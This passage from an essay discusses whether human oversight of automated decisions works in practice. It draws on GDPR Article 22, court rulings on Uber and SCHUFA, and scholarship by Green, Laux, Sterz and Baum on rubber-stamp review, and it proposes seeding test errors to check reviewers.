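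European data protection law already applies to some of the same decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each result as a token gesture. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

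In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud, so the restriction on automated decisions applied. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Such a lender may break the law even if an employee signs every refusal.

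*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares what 41 policies expect of overseers with research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that most people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Requiring oversight then makes things worse, he argued, because a government can adopt a flawed system, point to the human overseer as a safeguard, and blame the overseer when the system fails. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they start using it. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence.

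Later writers have mostly accepted his evidence and tried to say what better oversight would need. Johann Laux argued in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that institutions should assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and guard against this with measures such as limited terms and collective decisions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of it, self-control and suitable intentions. Someone who approves a loan refusal every three minutes may have the power and the intentions but probably lacks the knowledge. Baum and colleagues, who include Laux, would have much of the oversight take place before the system acts, though they acknowledge that this too could give an illusion of control.

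Green's demand for evidence is the most practical part of this debate, and Article 14 does not fully meet it. The article describes what an overseer must be able to do, but doesn't limit how many cases she may handle or set a minimum share of errors she must catch. A regulator could ask a bank to add wrong refusals to the loan decisions its reviewers check, and to publish how many they overturn. If they overturned almost none, the bank would have little basis for calling their approval a safeguard.
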